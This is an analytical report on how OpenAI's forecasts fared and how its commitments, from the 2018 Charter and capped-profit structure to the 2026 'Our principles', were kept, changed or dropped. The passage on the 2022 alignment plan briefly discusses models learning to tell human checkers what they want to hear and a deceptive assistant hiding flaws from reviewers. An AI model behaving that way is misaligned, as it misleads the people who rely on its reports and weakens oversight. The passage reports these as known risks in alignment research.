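Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that tracks predictions about AI, applies the strictest reading and marks the forecast as incorrect because no AI system reliably does this work "at professional standard without human oversight". It cites no study to support this. It also gives the predicted arrival as 2025 instead of 2026, and counts assembly-line work and companions against Altman, although he gave those until 2031.

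The site is probably still right that AI mainly assists professionals. Most of the attorneys in the Law360 survey used it in their own jobs, so a lawyer remained responsible for the work. But "without supervision" is ambiguous, because it could also describe the health advice ChatGPT gives people every day, which no doctor reads first. In the Gallup survey, 27% of those who had recently used AI for health information said they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they couldn't. For some of these people, the chatbot's answer was presumably the only advice they got. Unsupervised advice had therefore become common by March 2026, but not unsupervised practice, in which an AI system takes a professional's place and somebody is responsible for its mistakes.

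| Reading | Verdict | Brier score at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people use AI for it | True | 0.0025 |
| AI matches professionals in controlled tests | Depends on the test | 0.9025 − 0.9*r* |
| AI practises without supervision | Probably false | 0.9025 |

Altman's wording fits the first reading best, since he set no standard of quality and did not say the programs would replace anyone. But readers in 2021 could have taken him to mean more, because he described programs "that can think" in an essay about the falling price of labour.

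### Forecasts due in 2031 and 2033

The prediction about companions has already come true in a weak sense, more than four years early. One in ten adults in the Pew Research Center survey used chatbots for emotional support, and a smaller share used them for companionship. Altman will get little credit for this because he wrote "maybe even". If "maybe" means 50%, he scores 0.25 whether or not the prediction comes true.

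The factory prediction is further from being fulfilled. Boys Who Cried AI states that "no system does assembly-line work", but ordinary industrial robots already do some. A reasonable test for 2031 would be whether manufacturers routinely use machines that can learn a new assembly job from instructions or a demonstration. One impressive robot in one plant would not show that AI does assembly-line work in general.

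OpenAI forecast that AI might exceed expert skill in most domains by May 2033. AI research is a good domain for checking progress, because OpenAI knows the work well and has a strong reason to automate it. In its report *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents, programs that carry out tasks with little help, finish real research tasks alone.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
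|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates rose quickly but are well below the standard expected of an expert. They also vary with the kind of work. Agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

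OpenAI's figures suggest that agents do better on long tasks than they would if each part succeeded or failed independently. Agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so they would complete two independent ones 21% of the time, but they completed 35% of the tasks that were about twice as long. They presumably correct some of their own mistakes along the way. A project made of ten independent tasks with a 46% chance each would succeed less than once in 2,000 attempts, and the figures suggest that this is too pessimistic an estimate for real long projects.

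Altman made a much bolder claim about the same period at a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2026. He said that AI had mostly not been as smart as the smartest scientists at the start of the year and now mostly was, according to 24tv.ua's *Сем Альтман переконаний, що штучний інтелект перевершив найрозумніших учених світу*. His remark could be true while the forecast for 2033 remains far from met, because an AI system can excel at hard, well-defined problems and still fail to finish an ordinary afternoon's work.

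### Mathematics before factories

In the 2021 essay, Altman put scientific discovery last, some time after assembly-line work, but it now seems to be coming first. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 mathematics problems, followed by work in computer science and physics, according to the Romanian report *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică*.

The claims are large. One of the later manuscripts is about Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, which concerns the behaviour of waves. Another is about the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that no method can solve certain problems quickly. Most researchers believe the hypothesis, but OpenAI's result suggests it may be false. If the proof is right, faster methods might exist for some problems that people had considered hopeless.

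Outsiders have checked only part of this work. OpenAI released the mathematics directly for researchers to examine, and asked outside specialists to explain the computer science results in their own papers. Its physics partners may decide when to publish. Researchers complained that the company had left them to check a huge amount of machine-written mathematics for free, 24tv.ua reported. OpenAI maintained that the proofs were formally correct, but the explanations were so convoluted that specialists might need years to understand them. One scientist also accused the company of unfairly using his research in its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow.

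The predicted order would be wrong even if only a tenth of the 372 results (about 37) held up, because Altman didn't expect machines to make discoveries until the 2030s at the earliest. These results may not be the kind of discoveries that Altman (2021) said would "expand our concept of 'everything'", since a proof can't do that until someone understands it.

The reversal may have occurred because a program can attempt a mathematical proof thousands of times at little cost and software can check a formal proof line by line, whereas a factory robot that drops a car door damages it. Altman had noticed part of this pattern by April 2022, when he wrote that AI was affecting creative work before physical work, but he did not then move scientific discovery earlier in his forecast. According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), he told an audience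 on 1 December 2026 that few people had expected AI to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics. His own essay suggests that he did not expect this in 2021 either.

Altman's "recursive loop" has also begun, though people still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. For November's GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reported that one of them credited Codex with key insights, while another said the idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

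### The falling cost of intelligence

At the GovAI seminar in early 2022, Altman predicted that the cost of intelligence would halve every 18 to 24 months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 5.7 to 10 over five years.

Token prices fell much faster. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies charge by the token. In a February 2025 passage that Willison quotes, Altman wrote that the price per token fell about 150 times between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. If that took 16 months, the price halved every 2.2 months. Even his general rule of a tenfold fall each year means the price halves every 3.6 months. Both figures are Altman's own, and he chose an example from his own company's prices. But even if he exaggerated the fall tenfold, his 2022 forecast would still look far too cautious.

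At the seminar, however, Altman had meant the price of a completed task, not of a token. That price depends on three things:

price per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an older model charges $10 per million tokens, uses 10,000 tokens on a task and succeeds half the time. A completed task costs 20 cents. A newer model charges $1 per million but reasons at length, uses a million tokens and succeeds 80% of the time. A completed task now costs $1.25. The price per task has risen more than sixfold even though the price per token has fallen by 90%. A customer who needs the task done reliably may still prefer the newer model.

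In OpenAI's research figures, the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026, so the average number of attempts per success fell from 4.3 to 2.2. If the cost per attempt stayed the same, better reliability alone halved the cost of a completed task, but if agents were using twice as many tokens per attempt by October, it didn't fall.

OpenAI's total bill went up sharply. In mid-August the median researcher was using a little over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and by October the figure was $2,400. Researchers were handing over more tasks and often ran several agents at once, so the increase doesn't prove that each task became more expensive. But it does show that low token prices don't predict how much a company will spend on intelligence. Altman similarly wrote in 2025 that lower prices lead to much more use.

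His 2022 forecast was therefore clearly right if measured in tokens. But by his own definition, it remains unsettled for the most demanding work, because the models that do this work best also tend to use the most tokens.

### Companies and land

Altman calculated the payments from his proposed fund by assuming that American companies and private land would double in value in the ten years to March 2031. Steady growth at that rate would bring companies from $50 trillion to about $74 trillion by December 2026, and land from $30 trillion to about $45 trillion. The company total is easy to compare with the stock market, but the land total is harder to check.

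Altman did not adjust his figures for inflation, which makes the assumption easier to meet. If prices rose by 4% a year for ten years, companies that doubled in value in dollars would be worth only 35% more in real terms. They would still satisfy his assumption, even though he expected AI to make goods cheaper. Nobody can test his other assumption, that the tax would cut values by 15%, until a government introduces the tax.

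### Were OpenAI's leaders ahead of other forecasters?

OpenAI's leaders made bolder predictions about AGI than most of the experts who appeared beside them in Congress. Tim Persons of the GAO in 2018 and Gary Marcus in 2023 both spoke in terms of decades.

OpenAI's leaders look less unusual beside the Metaculus forecast that Scott Alexander cited in early 2023, which put superintelligence in 2031. If the chance is the same each year, a median eight years away implies a 58% chance within ten years. In May 2023, OpenAI called a somewhat less demanding milestone merely "conceivable" within ten years. Its leaders were therefore publicly predicting slower progress than these forecasters, or were at least more guarded. Even Metaculus's earlier forecast of 2043 would have implied about a 29% chance within ten years, which also fits "conceivable".

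OpenAI was further ahead in the staff vote before GPT-3 and in Brockman's private messages to Musk. The comparison is rough because the staff, Brockman and Metaculus were not all forecasting the same thing.

In December 2026, Altman said that when ChatGPT appeared, most people believed AI was out of reach. That may be true of the general public, but forecasters had already been giving dates for advanced AI for years.

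### OpenAI's timelines at the end of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the goal it set a year earlier of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company relied on its own measurements, described in *Research acceleration* (2026), the first of its two reports under that title. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain results. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

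OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Its July 2023 plan required a roughly human-level alignment researcher some time before mid-2027. The two goals are close enough to compare, because OpenAI expects that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research, so the target has slipped by at least eight months since 2023. The new date is also two months after the end of the ten-year timeline for AGI that Brockman gave Musk in 2018.

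A simple projection makes the new date look possible. Between March and October 2026, the odds that an agent would complete a two-to-four-hour task on its own rose by a factor of 2.9, and the odds for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose by a factor of 3.6. If they kept rising at those rates until March 2028, both success rates would reach about 92%. But a researcher's job is more than a series of tasks shorter than a day. OpenAI's researchers still decide which ideas to pursue, and most think they are better at this than the agents, although one told the company he had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

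OpenAI also warned that the pace of research would probably not rise as fast as these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate would limit the overall pace. If agents made half the work ten times faster and the other half took as long as before, research as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast.

So far the models have improved more steadily than the use of agents might suggest. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of AI capability. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 since late 2024. That is about a sixth faster, but the two figures come from different versions of the index.

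| When | Who | Expectation or target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Altman | Everyone can accomplish more than the most impactful person can today | 2035 |
| 2025 | Altman | AI surpasses people in every field | 2030 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher (target) | March 2028 |
| 1 December 2026 | Altman | What people expect of AI will have "totally changed" | End of 2027 |

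The first entry comes from the essay covered by PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on Earth will be capable of accomplishing*. The second is bolder than anything in the four texts, because it is an unqualified prediction about every field by 2030, whereas the texts describe only what is "conceivable" in "most domains" by 2033. IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026) referred back to this prediction in July 2026, when Altman said that people were now more or less living in the singularity. The last entry is almost impossible to score because nobody has recorded people's current expectations of AI in enough detail to measure the change.

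The March 2028 target may also depend on how cautious OpenAI decides to be. On 30 November 2026, the day before he predicted another year of acceleration, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. He wrote that near-term progress would depend on whether developers could monitor and align their systems, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

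## What OpenAI had committed to before ChatGPT

OpenAI made almost all of the promises that bound it at ChatGPT's release between April 2018 and March 2019, when it had no commercial product. After that, it mostly added policies and plans.

Besides the Charter and Altman's 2021 essay, the main sources are OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019); the March 2019 post about the capped-profit company; Altman's GovAI seminar; and OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). Any entry may have an earlier source.

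| Commitment or position | Earliest source | Date | Did it bind OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit humanity as a whole | Founding announcement | December 2015 | Yes, as a nonprofit's mission |
| Primary duty to humanity | Charter | April 2018 | Yes, by its own word |
| Avoid uses that unduly concentrate power | Charter | April 2018 | Yes, by its own word |
| Do the research needed to make AGI safe | Charter | April 2018 | Yes, by its own word |
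| Assist a safety-conscious project close to AGI | Charter | April 2018 | Yes, if the condition was met |
| Publish less as risks grow | Charter | April 2018 | No, a forecast |
| Governments should measure AI progress | Brockman's testimony | June 2018 | No, advice |
| Cap investors' returns | Capped-profit post | March 2019 | Yes, by contract |
| Put the mission and Charter before profit | Capped-profit post | March 2019 | Yes, by contract |
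| Release a model in stages | Update to the GPT-2 post | May 2019 | No, a practice |
| Tax companies and land | Altman's essay | March 2021 | No, advice |
| Deploy AI continuously on the way to AGI | GovAI seminar | Early 2022 | No, a policy |
| Share alignment research when safe | Alignment plan | August 2022 | Yes, with an exception |
| Use AI to do alignment research | Alignment plan | August 2022 | No, a research plan |

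OpenAI had published these promises, and breaking them would mainly have hurt its reputation. Some of them gained legal force in 2019.

### Duties to humanity

The goal of benefiting humanity is older than the Charter. Willison collected the mission statements from OpenAI's tax filings, and the 2016 statement already includes this goal. These statements have some weight because the tax authorities can use them to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption.

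OpenAI changed its mission statement over the years. Fortune (2026) showed that by 2020 OpenAI had dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". In 2021 it changed its aim from advancing "digital intelligence" to building "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The filings for both years still described the mission as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", although the nonprofit had by then controlled a company with investors for more than a year.

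In the Charter, OpenAI said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put somebody else's interests first, and that person can normally sue if the fiduciary doesn't. Humanity can't sue, but OpenAI's nonprofit status partly made up for this, since state attorneys general can act to protect a charity's mission.

OpenAI's promise about concentrating power is broader than people usually notice, because it covers harmful uses of "AI or AGI". It therefore applied to the company's ordinary products from the start, whereas the assist clause might not matter for decades. But the promise rules out only uses that "unduly" concentrate power, so a company that sold an AI system only to the richest firms in each industry could argue that it was concentrating power no more than usual.

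OpenAI also promised to do "the research required to make AGI safe" and to get other developers to adopt it. Nobody can tell how much research that is until somebody has built a safe AGI, so OpenAI could claim to be keeping the promise however few safety researchers it had. One check is the August 2022 plan, in which OpenAI admitted that it was "currently underinvested" in robustness (making systems behave well in unfamiliar conditions) and interpretability (understanding how they work inside).

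### GPT-2 and the publishing clause

Ten months after the Charter, OpenAI acted on its forecast that it would publish less. It had trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a passage for a page or more. It wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse or spam.

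On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2 and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing and described GPT-2 as potentially "the early beginnings of such concerns". The Charter had not required OpenAI to withhold anything, but the sentence let OpenAI present an unpopular decision as one it had already expected to make.

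OpenAI withheld the GPT-2 model but published the ideas behind it. It argued that controlling those ideas would slow the whole field, because they were central to AI research. OpenAI acknowledged that a capable team could therefore build its own GPT-2 from the paper. It hoped only to reduce how many organisations did so at first, and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the day after the announcement that academics who worked on language had reacted largely negatively. Some claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted media hype. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, objected that OpenAI had listed risks in bullet points without rigorously assessing them, which left outsiders unable to study the risks or look for remedies. It wanted academics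 to have the full model.

EFF's objection is the better one, because OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it expected to publish less of its ordinary research but also expected sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" to become more important. In February it had acted much more on the first expectation than on the second. It partly corrected this in May by releasing about 250,000 sample texts for each version and setting of the model, so that researchers could study how to detect machine-written text.

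OpenAI also introduced "staged release," publishing a family of models gradually so that people could assess each one before the next came out. The first public version had 117 million parameters, about 8% of the full model's total. The May version had 345 million, or 23%. OpenAI shared the two largest models with selected partners and released the full model to everyone that November.

In a follow-up six months after the announcement, OpenAI listed other groups that had made similar choices. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, released a conversational demonstration but not the large GPT-2 model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a comparable system, GROVER, and also withheld its larger versions. A few laboratories had evidently begun to consider whether to publish instead of publishing by habit, though they might have done this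 without OpenAI.

OpenAI called the policy an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The GPT-2 decision therefore set a precedent but did not oblige OpenAI to withhold later models.

### How the capped-profit company worked

A month after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI made promises that were harder to drop because it wrote them into contracts. Investors in the first round of the new company could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, if a $10 million investment produced $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap in advance and expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

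Very few investments return 100 times the money. An investor who reached the cap after ten years would have earned 58% a year. Investors in an ordinary start-up would give up almost nothing by accepting such a cap. TechCrunch reported worries that OpenAI would now be no different from other AI start-ups.

The cap makes more sense if OpenAI's leaders expected AGI. In the March 2019 post, OpenAI predicted that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. If it created 100 times what it owed, 99% of the value would go to the nonprofit. Anyone who doubted the forecast would have seen the cap as a very small promise.

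The nonprofit's board ran the company. It then had eight members, including three employees. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake at a time, which meant at most three members. Only members without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, and OpenAI specifically included decisions about payouts. Reid Hoffman was on the board and his charitable foundation was an investor, but OpenAI did not explain whether the foundation's stake counted as his.

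The nonprofit's powers depended on an operating agreement, the contract that sets out how the company is run and what duties its managers owe, and to whom. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes the agreement's central rule that the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The wording comes from OpenAI's website as it appeared in June 2023, and the full agreement is not public. But OpenAI had described the same rule in March 2019, and reproduced parts of the paperwork that investors and employees signed.

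This rule changes the usual position of a company's managers, who can expect trouble if they waste their shareholders' money. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, described it as a legally binding obligation on OpenAI's management. In a later version of the paperwork, OpenAI warned investors that it might never make a profit, that it could reinvest all its cash without owing them anything, and that they would be wise to see their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

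According to Not For Private Gain, neither the agreement nor the nonprofit's control was enough on its own. The agreement gave managers a duty to the mission, without which they could have weighed the mission against profit. The attorneys general could enforce that duty because they supervised the nonprofit, which managed the company. They would otherwise have had little power over the managers. The letter's signatories were arguing against a restructuring and had reason to stress the old arrangement's merits, but one of them, Page Hedley, had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018.

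The arrangement allowed the board to sacrifice profit for the mission but did little to require this. If the board turned down a lucrative product as too dangerous, investors could hardly complain. But if the board released that product because the mission needed money for more computers, it could say that profit and mission did not conflict, and the rule putting the mission first would never apply. OpenAI had also reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes".

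The March 2019 post contains a second version of the assist clause. In 2018 OpenAI had committed to stop competing with another project and help it if that project came close to AGI. In 2019 it said it was "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if investors got nothing. Merging goes further than assisting, and the new version doesn't require the other organisation to be close to AGI, but being "willing" to merge is weaker than committing to help.

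### Tracing the 2023 posts backwards

OpenAI's leaders made few new promises between 2019 and the release of ChatGPT. "Moore's Law for Everything" makes none on the company's behalf. Altman wanted the government to tax large companies and land, but did not offer to have OpenAI pay anything before the law required it. At the seminar, according to GovAI, he called his economic proposals "a starting point for the conversation".

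In the two years before ChatGPT, Altman was already describing policies that OpenAI later made famous. He described continuous deployment to GovAI's audience about a year before OpenAI argued for it in February 2023, and he gave the same reason, that society needs time to adapt. He also wanted OpenAI to learn how to align its systems long before it had anything recognisable as AGI.

The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 rested on reasoning similar to that behind OpenAI's 2022 policy of continuous deployment, but the practice was different. OpenAI had already built the strongest GPT-2 when it began to release the weaker versions, so it knew what was coming next and could stop at any size. With continuous deployment, it releases a system and then builds a stronger one whose abilities it can't be sure of in advance. Staged release therefore gives more protection against surprises. Because public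 explanations of the two are similar, it would be easy to date the policy to 2019 by mistake.

On 24 August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu published OpenAI's three-part plan to use AI for alignment. Leike had discussed the idea in his own post that March.

The first was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI reported that people preferred InstructGPT, which it had trained this way, to a model 100 times larger without this training. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. But the method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. When a task is too hard for them to check, a model may learn to tell them what they want to hear.

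The second part was to train AI systems to help people check. One OpenAI model wrote criticisms of its own summaries, and with its help people found 50% more flaws on average. A reader who would have found four of ten flaws alone would find six, but would still miss four, and a deceptive model would presumably not point those out. Leike and his colleagues recognised the related danger that the assistant's own biases could grow as people came to rely on it.

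In the third part, AI systems would do alignment research themselves, and people would mostly review it. This depends on reviewing research being "substantially easier" than producing it, and on these systems being easier to make safe than AGI. OpenAI's researchers hoped the systems would be safer because they could be narrow and would not need free access to the internet. But the researchers admitted that the least capable model that could help might "already be too dangerous". In March, Leike had also raised the risk that such a system might speed up AI research in general more than it sped up alignment.

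In the February 2023 post, OpenAI repeated the second and third parts of this plan in almost the same order. AI would first help people evaluate more complex models and later help find better alignment techniques. The post's only addition was that AI could help monitor complex systems. The research goal OpenAI announced in July 2023 also came from this plan, but its deadline was new. In 2022 the researchers had written that they did not know when models would be able to contribute.

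In the 2022 plan, OpenAI also said it was "committed to openly sharing our alignment research when it's safe to do so", because an unaligned AGI could endanger everybody. Its earlier promise in the Charter to spread safety research didn't include the condition about safety. The condition is reasonable, since some alignment methods also make a model more useful to people who want to misuse it, but OpenAI would decide when sharing was safe.

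OpenAI's GPT-2 post partly anticipated the February 2023 proposal that governments should have insight into large training runs. In the post, OpenAI asked governments to "more systematically monitor" the spread and effects of AI and to measure how capable it was becoming. The 2023 proposal was more intrusive, because governments could have done the earlier monitoring with published tests, without seeing inside any company.

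Three of the 2023 proposals do not appear in the Charter, the two 2019 posts or the August 2022 plan: independent audits before release, a limit on the growth of computing power, and an international inspectorate. Their absence doesn't prove that OpenAI had never supported them. Audits probably have a longer history at OpenAI, because its employees helped write a 2020 report that backed third-party audits of AI systems. The outside partners who received the larger GPT-2 models in 2019 also did work similar to an auditor's, though nothing suggests that they could block a release.

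The limit on computing power seems to be the newest of the three, since it conflicts with OpenAI's public plans at the time. In March 2019, OpenAI had created a new company so that it could increase its computing power faster.

### Expecting AGI without expecting ChatGPT

OpenAI had planned for a machine that could outperform people at most work, but not for a popular chatbot. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that, in a poll on the company's messaging system, most employees guessed the chatbot would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users. The highest bet on the first week was at least ten times too low. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023).

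The staff had sensible reasons for guessing low. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, citing current and former employees, reported that some staff thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta had withdrawn another system, Galactica, after three days. Mark Chen, later OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on OpenAI's podcast that there was "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch.

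ChatGPT's success surprised some of the people who built it more than others. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* about three months after the launch. Schulman had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, but not to become a mainstream success. Liam Fedus had thought the odds were against it because so many general-purpose chatbots had failed, though private tests had given him some confidence. Leike still couldn't explain its popularity.

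Schulman and Leike agreed that ChatGPT was not a technical breakthrough. Schulman said its raw abilities on standard tests did not differ much from those of earlier models, and Leike pointed out that customers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. ChatGPT let people use them through a free website and correct them in conversation. OpenAI therefore learned something about the public from ChatGPT's success, but little about how close the company was to AGI.

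OpenAI already had GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September 2026, Brockman recalled that GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022. He said it was obvious from the first conversation that this model would change the world. He wanted to launch ChatGPT mainly to get the computer systems working before GPT-4 came out. His "prediction error", he said, was not realising that people would love the older model, GPT-3.5. Once his colleagues had used a new model, they saw only the flaws in the previous one. OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test the chatbot.

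Brockman was speaking four years later, when GPT-4's importance was well known, so his certainty may have grown with time, and the dates are more useful. If GPT-4 was ready by August 2022, Altman may already have seen it when he told Hoffman that month that chatbots could finally work. In that case, when OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 about AI surpassing experts within ten years, their strongest technical evidence was probably nine months old. They could have held the same view before ChatGPT, although the money and competition that followed its success gave them a new reason to expect faster progress.

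The staff's low expectations also affected how they prepared for the launch. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that they had not seen ChatGPT as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in use and they considered that model safe enough. Employees and outside groups tried to make the chatbot misbehave, and limited tests suggested it was somewhat more truthful than other models. OpenAI then released ChatGPT under its existing standard.

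None of OpenAI's earlier commitments required more than that. The promises of 2018 and 2019 were mostly about AGI, profits and rival laboratories, and none included a test that a chatbot had to pass before millions of people could use it.

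## Which commitments were kept, changed or dropped

OpenAI made most of its commitments when it was a small laboratory, and has had to decide whether to keep, change or drop them since becoming a very large company. In the table, "weakened" means OpenAI still holds to part of a commitment, and "overtaken by events" means the situation the commitment was written for has passed.

| Commitment or position | Made | State in late 2026 |
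|---|---|---|
| Assist a safety-conscious project close to AGI | 2018 | Kept in writing, partly overtaken by events |
| Publish less as risks grow (a forecast) | 2018 | Came true, partly for a different reason |
| Cap investors' returns | 2019 | Abandoned |
| Put the mission before profit | 2019 | Weakened |
| Let the nonprofit govern AGI | 2019 | Abandoned |
| Submit to independent audits | February 2023 | Weakened |
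| Coordinate with other developers to slow down | February 2023 | Kept as an expectation |
| Licences and an international agency (a proposal) | May 2023 | Weakened |
| Give 20% of computing power to aligning superintelligence | July 2023 | Abandoned |

### "Our principles" and the Charter

"Our principles", from April 2026, is the closest thing OpenAI has published to a new Charter. Its five headings are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman used the term AGI twice in it, compared with twelve uses in the Charter, which is less than half as long. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that the emphasis had moved from long-term safety to the economy and the distribution of power, and suggested that political pressure might be one reason. Altman had given his own reason on his blog that month, writing that AGI has a "ring of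 power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring.

Altman's "Our principles" omits the assist clause, but it does not withdraw the Charter or even mention it. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact, and Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) reported in September that its definition of AGI had not changed. *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, which goes further than the evidence.

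OpenAI also can't easily take the Charter down. When it restructured in October 2025, it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which requires the new company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treats this as a renewed promise to stop and assist, and quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the group points out that the stop-and-assist clause isn't in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to legally bind the company. An official trying to enforce the clause would have to rely on the memorandum's one sentence about publishing the Charter.

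In place of the Charter's assist clause, the new principles have a sentence about working together. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This goes further than the assist clause in one respect, because OpenAI might have to wait even when it was in the lead. But it would be a much smaller sacrifice, since OpenAI would then carry on building AGI, whereas under the Charter it would help somebody else to do so. The sentence is also only an expectation, and it has no trigger, not even one as loose as the Charter's two years.

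The assist clause is an awkward first test of Altman's promise to be transparent about changes of principle. OpenAI had no change to explain if it still considers the clause binding, but if it considers the clause obsolete, it changed a principle without saying so in the same text where it promised to disclose such changes.

### Has the trigger been met?

Critics can argue that the clause already applies, largely by citing OpenAI's own leaders. Brockman closed the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with "Welcome to the AGI era" and, when asked about AGI, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." If AGI had arrived by then, the developers of the best rival models were presumably close to it too, and had been for some time. At least one of them, Anthropic, presents itself as a company founded to make AI safe. On this argument, OpenAI should have stopped competing with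 Anthropic a year or two ago.

OpenAI can't easily argue that Anthropic has the wrong values. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models without restrictions, and Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that Altman supported its position. But OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic, whatever the merits of the deal it was already discussing with the Pentagon. According to Desmarais, OpenAI signed a deal on 28 February and filled the gap Anthropic had left.

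One weak point in the argument is that the clause applies when another project comes close to AGI "before we do". If Brockman is right about Astra, OpenAI got there first and has no one to assist. But a rival might have been close in 2025, before OpenAI built Astra, in which case the clause would have applied.

A better reply is that Brockman was not using the Charter's definition of AGI. He told the same briefing that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". As Tech Trenches pointed out, OpenAI did not show that Astra outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. The launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval covers only single tasks, which are much easier than doing a job for months.

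Altman's forecast doesn't meet the Charter's trigger either. In 2025 he predicted that AI would surpass people in every field by 2030. If that is his median estimate and the chance is the same each year, then four years before that date, the chance of AGI arriving within two years is 29%. Another OpenAI leader has made a statement that does seem to satisfy the condition, and the Charter doesn't specify who should choose between them.

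There is also a practical objection to the clause, which OpenAI wrote expecting a single project to pull ahead near the end. Now that several developers are roughly level, OpenAI could stop competing with one of them and leave the others racing, perhaps with less careful companies in front. That is a good reason to rewrite the clause, for example as a promise to join whichever careful developers agree to combine, but OpenAI has not proposed any such change.

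新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) reported in October that Altman had described a future in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google merge, which resembles what Brockman recommended to Congress in 2018. In another, the first company to build self-improving AI wins the race the Charter warned about and uses the profits to melt everybody else's processors.

### The claim that Microsoft could block a merger

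The merge-and-assist clause may have been compromised as early as 2019. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker account of the negotiations over Microsoft's first investment. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman told the magazine he doesn't remember this.

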